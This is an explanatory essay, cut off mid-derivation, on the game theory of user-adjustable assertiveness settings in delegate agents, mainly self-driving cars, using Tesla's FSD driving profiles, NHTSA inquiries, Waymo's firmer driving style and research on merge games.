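# User-adjustable assertiveness in delegate agents and its collective outcomes

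## What an assertiveness setting is and what games it enters

Self-driving cars, bidding programs and negotiating programs act for their users in dealing with other people and other people's machines. Some have a control for how hard they compete, such as Tesla's driving profiles, which run from Sloth to Mad Max. A user's results depend partly on what other users have chosen, so these settings are a subject for game theory, the mathematical study of choices that affect one another's results.

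Two cars meet at a motorway on-ramp. Ruth's car is on the ramp, Omar's is in the lane it has to join, and there is one gap, which saves a few seconds for whichever car takes it. Ruth has chosen an assertive setting and Omar a gentle one, so her car accelerates into the gap and his car brakes. Omar notices this happening every morning and turns his setting up. At the next such merge, both cars go for the gap, both brake hard, and both lose more time than Omar used to lose alone. If thousands of owners reason as Omar did, some may gain while others lose, or they may all push one another to settings that nobody would have wanted at the start. Which of these happens bears on whether users should have the control at all.

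A *delegate agent* is a machine or program that acts for a user in dealings with others. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), an experiment on bargaining with AI help, the delegate makes the move itself, and the user can read its reasons but cannot veto or change what it does. A self-driving car is a looser example because the person inside can usually take over, though rarely in the second or two that a merge allows.

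An *assertiveness setting* is any control by which a user makes a delegate agent press its claim harder or yield more readily. It need not have a name like Mad Max. Ji and Levinson, in *Estimating the Social Gap with A Game Theory Model of Lane Changing*, represent a driver's aggressiveness by a single number between 0 and 1, written γ, which weighs danger against delay:

cost = γ × (chance of a crash × loss in a crash) + (1 − γ) × (value of time × time lost)

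A car with a low γ drives aggressively. Suppose going for a gap carries an expected crash loss of $3 and no delay, while waiting costs $1 of time and carries no risk. At γ = 0.5, going costs 1.50 and waiting costs 0.50, so the car waits. At γ = 0.2, going costs 0.60 and waiting costs 0.80, so the car goes for the same gap on the same road.

The merge is a *contested interaction*, a situation in which two or more parties want something that not all of them can have at once. Bidding for an item at auction and competing for a place in a queue are other examples. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone in it.

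### Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma

Two small games cover most cases, and both come from one model, which biologists call hawk-dove. Two parties compete for a prize worth V, and each either presses (a hawk) or yields (a dove). If one presses and the other yields, the one that presses takes the prize. If both yield, one of them gets the prize by luck, so each can expect V/2. If both press, each has an even chance of winning V or losing C, so each can expect (V − C)/2.

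In this example, the prize is worth 10 and the loss from a clash is 40. In each cell of the table, Ruth's payoff comes first and Omar's second.

| | Omar's car yields | Omar's car presses |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruth's car yields** | 5, 5 | 0, 10 |
| **Ruth's car presses** | 10, 0 | −15, −15 |

This is the *game of chicken*, named after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve is the coward. A car does best to press if the other yields and to yield if the other presses. *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities* describes two equilibria in which one side presses and the other yields, and a third in which each side presses with probability V/C.

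Road rules exist partly to pick one of the two lopsided equilibria in advance. If everyone knows that the car nearer the gap goes first, nobody clashes, and over many merges each driver sometimes goes first. An assertive setting matters where the rule is vague or where a car can gain by ignoring it.

Now let a clash cost 8 instead of 40. Only the bottom right-hand cell changes.

| | Omar's car yields | Omar's car presses |
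|---|---|---|
| **Ruth's car yields** | 5, 5 | 0, 10 |
| **Ruth's car presses** | 10, 0 | 1, 1 |

That change turns the game into a *prisoner's dilemma*. Ruth does better by pressing whether Omar's car yields (10 against 5) or presses (1 against 0), and the same is true for Omar. So both press and get 1 each, when both could have had 5. The name comes from a story about two suspects in separate cells. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but if both confess, they do worse than if both had kept quiet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) lays out the general form, in which the four payoffs rank from best to worst as pressing alone, both yielding, both pressing, and yielding alone. In Chicken the last two are swapped, so both pressing is worse than yielding alone.

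For a merge, that depends on how bad a clash is. A collision is far worse than losing a few seconds, so a merge that risks one is clearly chicken. But if both cars reliably brake in time, the clash is only a delay, and the harm may be close to the value of the gap. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026) provides some direct evidence that people treat encounters with automated vehicles as chicken. In its controlled experiment with a physical vehicle, a step-by-step version of the game called Sequential Chicken could explain how pedestrians behaved. The result covers only pedestrians, so it leaves open what two cars with owner-chosen settings would do.

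### Why a cheaper clash can leave everyone worse off

Suppose many users meet in random pairs, and a share h of them press. *Rapid environmental change in games* (Trimmer, Barrett and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard calculation. On average, a user who presses gets (1 − h)V + h(V − C)/2 from an encounter, and a user who yields gets (1 − h)V/2. Whenever one style earns more, users of the other have a reason to switch, so the population settles where the two earn the same. If C is larger than V, this is at h = V/C.

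With a prize of 10 and a clash cost of 40, the stable share of users who press is 25%. A user who presses meets a yielder three times in four and takes 10, and otherwise clashes and gets −15 on average, for an overall average of 3.75. A user who yields also averages 3.75, getting 5 from splitting the prize with another yielder three times in four and nothing otherwise. If half the users pressed instead, pressing would average −2.5 and yielding 2.5, so some users would lower their settings.

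The average payoff at this equilibrium is (V/2)(1 − V/C). Once C falls to V or below, pressing is never the worse choice. Everyone is a hawk in the traditional game, as *The promotion of cooperation by the poor in dynamic chicken games* notes, and the payoff is simply (V − C)/2. With the prize fixed at 10:

| Cost of a clash | Users who press | Encounters that end in a clash | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
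| 40 | 25% | 6.25% | 3.75 |
| 20 | 50% | 25% | 2.5 |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 4 |

Reducing the damage from a clash, C, from 40 to 20 leaves everyone worse off because clashes become more common. Only clashes destroy anything. Without one, the parties receive the whole prize, an average of 5 each, while a clash takes away an average of C/2 per party. When C is 40, one encounter in sixteen ends in a clash, which takes an average of 20 from each party, so the average loss per encounter is 1.25 each. When C is 20, each party is twice as likely to press, so clashes are four times as common. Each clash takes an average of 10 per party, so the average loss per encounter doubles to 2.5 each.

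This can only go on until everyone presses, which happens when the cost of a clash equals the value of the prize. The average payoff is lowest at that point, at zero, and every encounter is a clash. Below that cost, clashes cannot become more frequent, so each further cut in their cost raises the average payoff. The payoff is 1 at a cost of 8 and 4 at a cost of 2, and it approaches 5 as the cost nears zero, because a clash without a cost is just a coin toss for the prize. Trimmer and colleagues prove that, above the turning point, raising the cost of a clash always raises the average payoff when users adjust fully, because the derivative of the payoff with respect to C is V²/(2C²), which is always positive.

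The condition "when users adjust fully" is important here. Trimmer and colleagues, who are biologists, study what happens to animals right after their environment changes, and find that it depends on how the mix of hawks and doves came about. Users who pick a setting and leave it alone resemble animals born as hawks or doves. Suppose the cost of a clash drops from 40 to 20 and nobody changes their setting. A quarter of users still press, and they now average 6.25, while the yielders stay at 3.75. The overall average rises to about 4.4, so anyone who measured the effect in that period would report an improvement. Then the yielders notice that the others are doing better, more of them turn the setting up, and the average falls to 2.5.

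A bigger prize can do the same kind of harm. With clashes costing 20, raising the prize from 10 to 15 leads 75% of users to press and lowers the average payoff from 2.5 to about 1.9. In the paper's general result, raising the prize lowers the average payoff whenever the prize is already worth more than half the cost of a clash. A gap is presumably worth more in heavy traffic, when the next one may take a long time to appear, so under the model drivers would press most in the conditions where clashes delay everyone else most.

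When two cars brake hard at a merge, they delay every driver behind them. This delay is an *externality*, a harm that falls on people who did not make the choice. The averages in the tables above leave it out, so they make the aggressive settings look better than they are.

They also assume that a given loss hurts everyone equally. *The promotion of cooperation by the poor in dynamic chicken games* instead lets the value of winning or losing depend on a player's wealth. When half the population presses, players below a certain level of wealth do better to yield, even if the loss from a clash is smaller than the prize, which would make pressing the better choice in the traditional game. If that carries over to machines, the users who turn the setting up will tend to be those who can best absorb a clash, and part of what they win will come from people less able to absorb one.

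### The game between the users

Ruth chooses once, in a menu, how assertively her car merges, and the car applies that setting to every merge for weeks. This creates two games, one inside the other. The cars play each merge in a few seconds, while the owners play a slower *meta-game* in which they choose settings and their payoff is how the merges turn out on average. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, define the meta-game formally for users who report figures to learning programs. In one of their examples, aggressive reports leave two firms in a sort of prisoner's dilemma.

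An owner who picks a car's assertiveness setting from a menu has to choose without knowing who the car will meet, and the choice holds until the owner changes it. A person driving can instead assess the other car and back off. Fixing the choice in advance is an advantage under some conditions.

### Commitment, and who can see the setting

*Commitment* means binding oneself to a course in advance so that others, seeing it, adapt to it. The standard illustration comes from the game of chicken. As the two cars approach, one driver pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window in full view of the other. The first driver can no longer swerve, so the second must choose between yielding for 0 and crashing for −15. Yielding is the better choice, so the first driver wins by giving up the option to swerve.

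Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, analyzes disputes in which more for one side means less for the other, such as two dynamite trucks meeting on a road wide enough for one. He describes bargaining strength as "the power to bind oneself". In his main example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. The seller knows the buyer would go higher, so merely insisting on $16,000 is unconvincing. The buyer therefore makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost him a total of $22,000, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can either take $16,000 or lose the sale.

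Schelling also pointed out that a bargaining agent can serve the same purpose as the bet. If the agent's instructions are hard or impossible to change, and the other side can see this, the other side has nobody to argue with. A delegate agent with a fixed setting can fit that description well, perhaps better than any human agent could, but in a real product the setting may be easy to change, or the other side may be unable to see that it is fixed.

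The instructions work as a commitment only if they are hard to undo. In the house example, the seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet. An assertiveness setting has the same weakness if the owner can turn it down in a moment, or if a collision-avoidance system always overrides it in the last half-second. Another driver who knows that the car will brake in the end has no reason to yield to it.

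For a setting to work as a commitment, the other side also has to see it. Schelling called a commitment that the opponent cannot see a needless surrender of flexibility. When settings are hidden, other drivers react to the average car on the road. At a clash cost of 40, a quarter of cars press, and Ruth averages 3.75 with either setting because the choice hardly changes what anyone expects. If a roof light shows the setting, the choice can be worth the whole prize of 10. When the light shows that Ruth's car will never yield, any opponent who can still adapt gives way, and Ruth gets 10. When it shows that the car always yields, opponents can press without risk, and Ruth gets 0 if they do.

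Drivers can exploit a self-driving car that they know is cautious. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) uses the example of a one-lane bridge where the car closer to the bridge has the right of way. A human driver arriving from the far side can go first anyway, and a self-driving car with hard-coded caution then has to back off to avoid a collision, even though it has the right of way. Drivers don't need a roof light to identify such a car once they have learned that its make always gives way, because they can recognise the badge on the bonnet.

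Visible firmness also has a drawback when two committed parties meet. Schelling imagined a buyer and a seller who bargain by letter, with each letter binding once signed. If both sign before either letter arrives, they are committed to incompatible prices and there is no sale. The equivalent on the road is two cars that will not yield, with a payoff of −15 each. A party can avoid this by noticing the other's commitment in time, but being able to notice it is also a weakness. Schelling observed that a party known to be unable to receive messages has an advantage, because nothing the other side announces can deter it. A car that ignored other cars' displayed settings would have the same advantage. Schelling added that where both sides fear a deadlock, they may prefer to agree on secrecy, which suggests that hiding everyone's settings could sometimes be the better rule.

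All this applies to chicken. In a prisoner's dilemma, an opponent's unconditional commitment to press or to yield makes no difference, because pressing is the better reply to both. The argument for pressing requires only that each player knows their own payoffs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes. A conditional commitment to yield if the other party yields, and otherwise to press, could help. People find such promises hard to make credible in a single encounter. This may be easier for programs, because one program might be able to read another's source code and choose its move accordingly. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) describes this possibility as a kind of commitment unavailable to humans. An ordinary car or bidding tool doesn't show its code to the other side. In *Choose Your Agent*, for instance, bargainers could not even tell whether the person opposite was using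 AI help.

### Three ways it can turn out

When many users can turn the setting up, the games above allow three different results. These are easy to confuse, but they require different remedies.

The mildest outcome is a stable mix of styles in which some users press, most yield, and neither group would gain by switching. The game of chicken produces this mix when the settings are hidden and clashes cause large losses. The mix limits itself because users gain less from pressing as more of them do it. It is still wasteful, since users get 3.75 each out of a possible 5, but the waste falls about equally on gentle users, who often lose a little, and assertive users, who occasionally lose a lot.

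A race to commit first can only happen if settings are visible and hard to reverse. Whoever locks in a firm setting first gets the reward, and latecomers do best to give way. One group can end up taking 10 in repeated encounters while the other gets nothing, and this arrangement can last because the second group is better off yielding. The danger to both comes before the arrangement has settled, when two parties may each believe they were first.

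In a true arms race, turning the setting up is the best reply whatever the others have done, yet all the users end up worse off than if they had left their settings low. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone gets 1 instead of 5. A user who turns the setting down alone gets 0, so users can escape only through a rule or an agreement. The two-choice table shows a single jump, but on a control with many positions users could climb one notch at a time, each notch bringing a small gain over the neighbours and a small loss to everyone together. Trimmer and colleagues cite a similar case in animal breeding. When breeders selected group-housed quail by each bird's own egg count, the resulting groups did significantly less well than those bred by selecting whole groups, because picking the best individual layers had also meant picking the aggressive ones.

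A loss for everyone is therefore not enough to prove an arms race, because everyone also loses in a stable mix of settings. A better test is which change benefits a single user after the others have turned their settings up. If that user gains by turning their own down, settings will stop rising before they reach the maximum.

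## Tesla's driving profiles, from Sloth to Mad Max

Tesla's driving profiles let an owner choose how the car behaves while the company's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software, or FSD, is driving. FSD steers, brakes, changes lanes and handles junctions, but the person at the wheel has to watch the road and take over when necessary. *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 新浪网, reports that FSD had 1.48 million paying users by mid-2026, so the game between users already has many possible players.

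### From three profiles to five

The name Mad Max dates from 2018. Jalopnik's *Tesla Deploys 'Mad Max' Mode, Immediately Triggers NHTSA Investigation* reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, originally described the mode as a way of muscling through dense stop-and-go traffic. When Tesla announced its motorway feature Navigate on Autopilot that October, Mad Max was the top choice in the lane-change menu, above Mild and Average. On Mild, the car suggested overtaking only when traffic held it well below the driver's chosen speed, while on Mad Max it did so when it was just below that speed. The driver still had to confirm each lane change, so the setting mostly controlled how often the car made suggestions.

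In the 2021 test version of FSD, Tesla offered Chill, Average and Assertive profiles, which the car now acted on without asking the driver for confirmation. According to the on-screen descriptions, Chill meant a larger following distance and fewer lane changes to gain speed. Average meant a medium following distance and possible rolling stops, in which the car creeps past a stop sign without halting. Assertive meant a smaller following distance, more frequent lane changes, staying in the overtaking lane and possible rolling stops.

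The rolling stops led to a recall of 53,822 cars in early 2022. In its recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, Tesla explained that a car could pass an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph. The software allowed this only if it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, visibility was good enough, and every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less. After two meetings with the regulator, Tesla agreed to disable the feature with a software update, though it knew of no crashes or injuries from it.

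A rolling stop at an empty junction is hardly a contested interaction, since nobody else is there to lose anything. The car breaks a traffic law to save a few seconds, and the danger is that the software has missed somebody. A smaller following distance, however, closes a gap that another driver may want to use. The recall removed the rolling stop, which was plainly illegal, but left the competitive parts of the Assertive profile unchanged.

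By 2025 the choices were called Chill, Standard and Hurry. Tesla began releasing FSD version 14 in early October that year. It announced one additional speed profile, presumably Sloth, in the release notes, which Electrek published as *Tesla FSD v14 release notes* (2025). Mad Max followed in version 14.1.2. SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention* quotes a post of 16 October from an owner who had just received it.

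### What each profile changes

The table takes its definitions of the five profiles from Tesla's owner's manual, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, except for Sloth's lane behaviour, which comes from the release notes in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20*.

| Profile | Speed | Lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Sloth | Under the speed limit | More conservative choice of lane than Chill |
| Chill | No separate description | Slower lanes, minimal lane changes |
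| Standard | Normal, adjusted to the flow of traffic | No separate description |
| Hurry | Faster | More frequent lane changes |
| Mad Max | Faster than Hurry | Frequent lane changes, more so than Hurry according to the release notes |

Tesla doesn't give speeds in miles per hour or rates of lane changing for the profiles. The 2021 descriptions included following distance, but the current ones don't. In the manual, Tesla mentions that FSD keeps a distance from the car ahead but doesn't link that distance to the profile. Tesla also doesn't explain what a car on Mad Max does when another driver wants the same gap, the situation Ruth and Omar faced at the on-ramp.

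The profiles still count as an assertiveness setting. A lane change in busy traffic takes a gap that another driver might have used, so a car that changes lanes more often competes with other drivers more often. Tesla also uses the word "assertive" in its notes for an earlier-numbered build, available in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.16*: "The more assertive the profile, the higher the max speed."

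Testers' reports go beyond Tesla's descriptions. Jalopnik, citing the news site Electrek, mentions cars driving at least 15 mph over the speed limit and failing to stop at stop signs. Jalopnik concludes that the software must be breaking the law deliberately, because Tesla's cameras can read the signs, but a camera that can usually read a sign may still miss one. The reports are anecdotes from the first days of a new mode, when testers were looking for extreme behaviour, so they can't show how often cars drove this way.

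Some owners later complained that Standard was too fast, and others that Mad Max sometimes drove below the speed limit, according to another Chinese portal, 凤凰网's *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026). The same article describes profiles changing from one software update to the next, sometimes by a lot. An owner who leaves a car on Hurry for a year may therefore have had several different settings. Users choose a profile, but Tesla decides how it drives and can make every car on Mad Max gentler or more aggressive with one update.

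Before version 14, owners could set a maximum speed for FSD, and many would like that control back. In August 2026 Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, indicated that Tesla had no plans to restore it and called such a control an "anti pattern", meaning a design that looks helpful but works badly. Without it, owners who want frequent lane changes at a moderate speed have no suitable profile, because each one sets both together, so choosing Mad Max for its lane changes also means accepting its speed.

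Tesla describes the Standard profile as adjusting to the flow of traffic, and the manual lists the speed of other vehicles as an input for every profile. If enough owners choose Mad Max that traffic speeds up, nearby cars on Standard may speed up too, even though their owners haven't changed any settings. Slow traffic could hold back even the fast profiles. The manual doesn't give enough detail to tell how strong either effect is.

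### How the control fits the games between users

An owner can change the profile in a menu or by rolling a scroll button on the steering wheel, even while FSD is driving. The car saves each driver's chosen profile between trips. As of May 2026, the manual listed Sloth as the default. Drivers therefore get the gentlest style unless they change it, and anyone using Mad Max chose it at some point, though perhaps months ago.

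This makes the profile a poor commitment in Schelling's sense. The owner can change it with a thumb, and the manual describes it as appearing only on the car's own touchscreen. Another driver can see that a car is a Tesla but usually can't tell whether FSD is on, let alone which profile is active. Other drivers may give way to a car in Mad Max because it is approaching fast, not because they know its profile, and a human driver can get the same response by approaching fast.

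A race to commit first is therefore unlikely with the present design. That leaves a stable mix of styles or an arms race. Tesla's descriptions don't show which, because they don't cover the results of using a profile.

Tesla's cars can also adjust to their owners by learning from overrides. In November 2026 Tesla began giving early-access users version 15 of FSD, which can slow down for speed cameras. If the driver overrides this twice at the same camera, the car remembers the preference, as Nedelea explains in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*. This is only loosely an assertiveness setting, because a speed camera isn't competing for the road. But the same method could teach a car how its owner likes to merge, and owners could then make their cars more aggressive without opening a menu. Tesla may well do this, since Elluswamy has repeated Musk's aim of fitting FSD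 more closely to each driver's preferences.

### The regulator's response

NHTSA responded to Mad Max within days. Shepardson (2025), in *US agency acts over reports of Tesla 'Mad Max' driver assistance mode*, reported on 24 October that the agency was asking Tesla for information after social media posts suggested that cars in this mode could exceed speed limits. NHTSA said the human at the wheel is "fully responsible for driving the vehicle" and for obeying traffic laws. The agency does not appear to have published any result of this inquiry by December 2026.

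Press coverage often mentions the inquiry alongside a larger investigation into traffic violations by cars using FSD, which NHTSA had already opened on 7 October. The opening document, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), covers an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles and counts 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, with no deaths. Most of the reports concerned cars that ran red lights or entered lanes meant for oncoming traffic. In six crashes, a Tesla entered a junction on a red light and collided with other vehicles, and four of them caused injuries. Some of the cars had stopped completely, then driven on while the light was still red.

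None of those 58 reports can involve Mad Max. NHTSA already had them when it opened the investigation, nine days before the owner's post about receiving the new mode. Some of the cars may have been on Hurry or the older Assertive profile, but the opening document doesn't mention profiles. The violations look more like errors than competition for space. On the document's evidence, a car that stops at a red light and then pulls away while it is still red isn't competing for a gap in traffic, and a gentler setting might have made no difference.

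In December 2025 NHTSA sent Tesla its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). By then the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from manufacturers and 4 media reports. It asked for the software version, location and driver alerts in each incident, and for a timeline of each alleged crash beginning 30 seconds before the first violation. It did not ask which profile the driver had chosen, and its list of violations did not include speeding, the main worry about Mad Max.

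In September 2026, the investigation was still in its first stage, a preliminary evaluation, according to 新浪网. NHTSA had not ordered a recall. A preliminary evaluation can lead to the case being closed, a recall, or a more detailed engineering analysis.

NHTSA has upgraded a separate investigation, into FSD's performance in poor visibility such as sun glare and fog, to an engineering analysis. The agency's summary of the upgrade lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. The investigation examines whether the software detects when its cameras' view is impaired, which is a problem on any profile. Electrek counted three federal FSD investigations in March 2026, including one into Tesla's crash reporting.

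Concerns about speeding arose again in October 2026, this time over Tesla's robotaxis. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records a petition to investigate an estimated 1,000 vehicles. The file lists four incidents and no crashes. NHTSA has until about 21 January 2027 to grant or deny the petition, according to Lambert's *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (2026).

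Under the agency's position on responsibility, the owner gets the speeding ticket and so has a reason for restraint. Tesla has taken the same position. The release notes for the higher-numbered build include a sentence, missing from those for the lower-numbered one, that makes the driver responsible for the car's speed at all times. But the owner can no longer set that speed as a number and can only influence it through the profile or by taking over. Tickets also cover only illegal driving, so an owner whose car repeatedly takes gaps from other drivers, legally and without a crash, faces no penalty for the delays behind it.

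### Missing figures for each profile

Tesla's manual and release notes and NHTSA's documents on these cases don't show how much driving or how many crashes happen on each profile. Tesla does publish totals for FSD as a whole, but these combine all the profiles, so they can't be used to compare Sloth with Mad Max. According to Tesla figures reported by 新浪网, cars had driven more than 10 billion miles on FSD by May 2026, with one major collision per 5.3 million miles. Critics object that drivers tend to use such systems on easier roads, so comparing these figures with all human driving is unfair.

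Comparing the safety of the profiles would require the miles driven on each, as well as crash counts. Suppose that 20 of every 100 FSD crashes happened on Mad Max. If owners drove a tenth of their FSD miles on that profile, its crash rate would be 2.25 times the rate on the others. If they drove two fifths of their FSD miles on it, the ratio would be 0.375. Nobody outside Tesla can find the mileage for each profile in these documents. NHTSA asked Tesla for miles driven with FSD on and off, but not for a breakdown by profile.

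Even with the miles driven in each profile, a comparison would have to account for who chose it and when. People may choose Mad Max when they are late or in heavy traffic, and those who choose it may also drive more aggressively when they take over. A fair test would compare similar trips by similar drivers, or have Tesla assign the profiles at random.

Public crash records offer little evidence about the driving profiles. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three further fatal US crashes from redacted federal files. A count that combines FSD with Autopilot, Tesla's older and simpler system, can't isolate the effect of a profile.

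This evidence is therefore not enough to conclude that Mad Max causes more crashes, or that it is as safe as Standard. Nor can anyone tell from it whether owners have been choosing more assertive profiles over time, as they would in an arms race. To show that, Tesla would have to publish each profile's share of miles every month, ideally by city, since an arms race should appear first where many FSD cars meet one another. The effect on other drivers would need separate measurements, because crash data don't include a driver who brakes for a Tesla and loses five seconds.

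The available profiles also vary by country. All five were still in place in August 2026, according to 凤凰网, and Nedelea's account of version 15 mentions no change to them. But when version 14 reached Australia in June, The Driven listed only Sloth, Chill, Standard and Hurry. This difference could eventually be useful to researchers because the setting is capped in Australia but not in the United States, although the two countries' roads differ in many other ways.

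### Waymo's choice for a whole fleet

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, also made its cars more assertive in 2025, but it made the decision itself. In WSJ's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, describes the aim as "confidently assertive" driving. Riders appear to have no comparable control, so a nervous passenger gets the same driving style as one who is running late.

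People in San Francisco noticed the change before Waymo explained it to the newspaper. In June, SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) described cars that began to roll forward at a crosswalk when a pedestrian had nearly cleared the road. In the Journal's article, a Waymo started accelerating as soon as a man walking to the gym had passed its front. By December the complaints were more serious. The introduction to a radio interview with the Journal's reporter, WUKY's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), mentions abrupt lane changes, illegal U-turns and risky manoeuvres. These are again anecdotes, and they don't show whether Waymo's cars had become more dangerous overall.

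Ludwick argues that overly passive cars disrupt traffic, and that a firmer style was "really necessary" for Waymo to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco. A car that waits for a perfectly clear gap holds up everyone behind it, so up to a point, more assertive driving can help other people as well as the passenger. Other drivers can also take advantage of a car they know will always yield. The argument is plausible, but it comes from Waymo itself, and Ludwick gives no figures in the article for delays before and after the change.

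Tesla promotes the profiles mostly by their benefits to the person in the car. The company reposted a description of Mad Max that ended, "If you are running late, this is the mode for you." The same post praised the car for weaving through traffic at an incredible pace. Tesla also presents the profiles as a way to suit people's different tastes. This is reasonable when the choice affects only comfort inside the car, but in traffic, some of the time a late owner saves may be time lost by people who have to brake.

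The argument that timid cars block the road supports making every car firm enough to merge, which a company can do without giving users an adjustable setting. The argument that users differ in how much they value their time does support a setting, but the people harmed by an aggressive choice may have had no part in it.

Fleet ownership also changes the incentives. In the game of chicken from the previous section, two cars that both press lose a total of 30. If Waymo owns both cars, it bears the whole loss, so it has good reason to stop them from clashing. Two Tesla owners each consider only their own share. Waymo's advantage doesn't extend to encounters with pedestrians or human drivers, where the company can gain time by leaving the other person worse off, just as a Tesla owner can, and it makes that choice for every car at once.

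## Who yields when two cars meet at a merge

Traffic researchers modelled merges like Ruth and Omar's as games long before Tesla sold a car with a Mad Max setting. In *A merging-giveway interaction model of cars in a merging section*, Kita (1999) pointed out that many earlier studies considered only how main-road traffic affects the merging car. Main-road drivers also react to the merging car, often by "giving way", which in this paper means moving to the next lane. Kita therefore modelled a merge as a game in which each driver predicts the other's action and chooses the best reply, and applied the model to video recordings of real merges. In Kita's *Game theoretical analysis of interaction between merging and through cars at on-ramps*, drivers can also use mixed strategies, choosing each action with a certain probability.

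In later versions the main-road car usually stays in its lane. In Ji and Levinson's game, the merging car chooses whether to change lanes, and the other car chooses whether to yield or accelerate to close the gap. The two-player game is still in common use, and Lin and Tian (2025) call merging "a classic setting" for it in *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving*.

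Real drivers are less aggressive than the game predicts. Ji and Levinson compared their model with 744 lane changes filmed on a Californian highway in 2005. They assumed that every driver gave safety and time equal weight. The model predicted that most merging drivers would certainly go, but the median observed figure was about 74%. It also predicted that most main-road drivers would never yield, but about 12% did. A car programmed to minimize only its owner's risk and delay might therefore drive more aggressively than the people around it, even on a neutral setting.

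### Aggressiveness as a number

The simplest way to add aggressiveness to the game is a weight between 0 and 1 that trades safety against speed. Hang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Driving Conflict Resolution of Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, call the weight κ:

cost = (1 − κ) × safety cost + κ × cost of going slowly

The safety penalty rises as the time to a collision shrinks, and the speed penalty rises as the car falls further below its maximum speed. A high κ makes the car aggressive, whereas a high γ in Ji and Levinson's formula makes it cautious by putting more weight on crashes. But in their simulations, Ji and Levinson call the car with the higher γ the aggressive one, which contradicts the formula. The simulations therefore can't show what happens when one driver becomes more aggressive, though they are still useful for comparing selfish with cooperative driving.

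Hang and colleagues suggest that elderly or pregnant passengers would prefer a safer, more comfortable ride, while commuters would want to save time at rush hour. Both preferences are reasonable, but κ also determines how much danger the car may create for the people in the other car, whose preferences aren't in the formula.

*A Stackelberg Game Theoretic Model of Lane-Merging* (Yoo and Langari, 2020) represents a driver's aggressiveness with a number q, which is 0 for a completely cautious driver, 0.5 for a normal one and 1 for a completely aggressive one. Among other effects, a higher q makes the driver look less far ahead in time when judging a gap. Suppose a car in the next lane is approaching 5 metres per second faster than the merging car. A driver who looks two seconds ahead allows 10 metres for the difference in speed, while one who looks one second ahead allows only 5. The more aggressive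 driver therefore accepts gaps that the cautious one refuses. In one simulation, the aggressive and normal drivers merged ahead of the nearest competing car, while the cautious driver slowed down and merged behind the car following that one.

### Which car goes first

Yoo and Langari's model is a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader moves first and a follower makes the best reply. In the game of chicken, moving first works like a visible commitment to press, so the follower yields and the leader gets a payoff of 10.

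On a real road, nobody assigns these roles. Geary, Ramamoorthy and Gouk (2020), in *Resolving Conflict in Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, simulated two cars whose programs assigned the roles differently. The cars started roughly side by side in adjacent lanes, and one had to move into the other's lane. Each run had a 10-second limit, and any failure counted as the full 10 seconds.

| Roles assumed by the two programs | Average time to finish |
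|---|---|
| Both treat the merging car as leader | 6.25 s |
| Both treat the other car as leader | 4.87 s |
| Each treats its own car as leader | 9.89 s |
| Each treats the other car as leader | 10.0 s |

When both cars tried to lead, they almost always failed to finish safely. When both tried to follow, each kept making room for the other and neither completed its manoeuvre. They did much better when they agreed on an order, whichever car led, though a merging car that cut in from too far back could still cause a collision.

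In the second kind of failure, both cars hesitate until the gap closes, and neither gets anything. The hawk-dove table leaves this outcome out. It gives two yielding cars 5 each, which assumes that one of them eventually takes the gap. Turning down every car's assertiveness setting therefore doesn't guarantee a smooth merge.

### Putting a weight on the other driver's payoff

Psychologists use *social value orientation* to describe how much a person cares about someone else's results compared with their own. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues, in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, write it as an angle φ:

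score = cos(φ) × own payoff + sin(φ) × other's payoff

At 0° the driver is egoistic and counts only their own payoff. At 45° the driver is prosocial and counts both drivers' payoffs equally, and at 90° the driver is altruistic and counts only the other's. At −45° the driver is competitive and counts their own payoff minus the other's, so a loss to the other driver is worth as much as an equal gain of their own. Schwarting and colleagues note that a self-driving car's angle could be "specified as user input", which would make it an assertiveness setting.

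The payoffs from the game of chicken show what such a setting would do. Suppose Omar's car yields. If Ruth's car presses, she gets 10 and he gets 0, for a score of 10 cos φ. If her car yields as well, they get 5 each on average, for a score of 5 cos φ + 5 sin φ. Pressing scores higher when

10 cos φ > 5 cos φ + 5 sin φ

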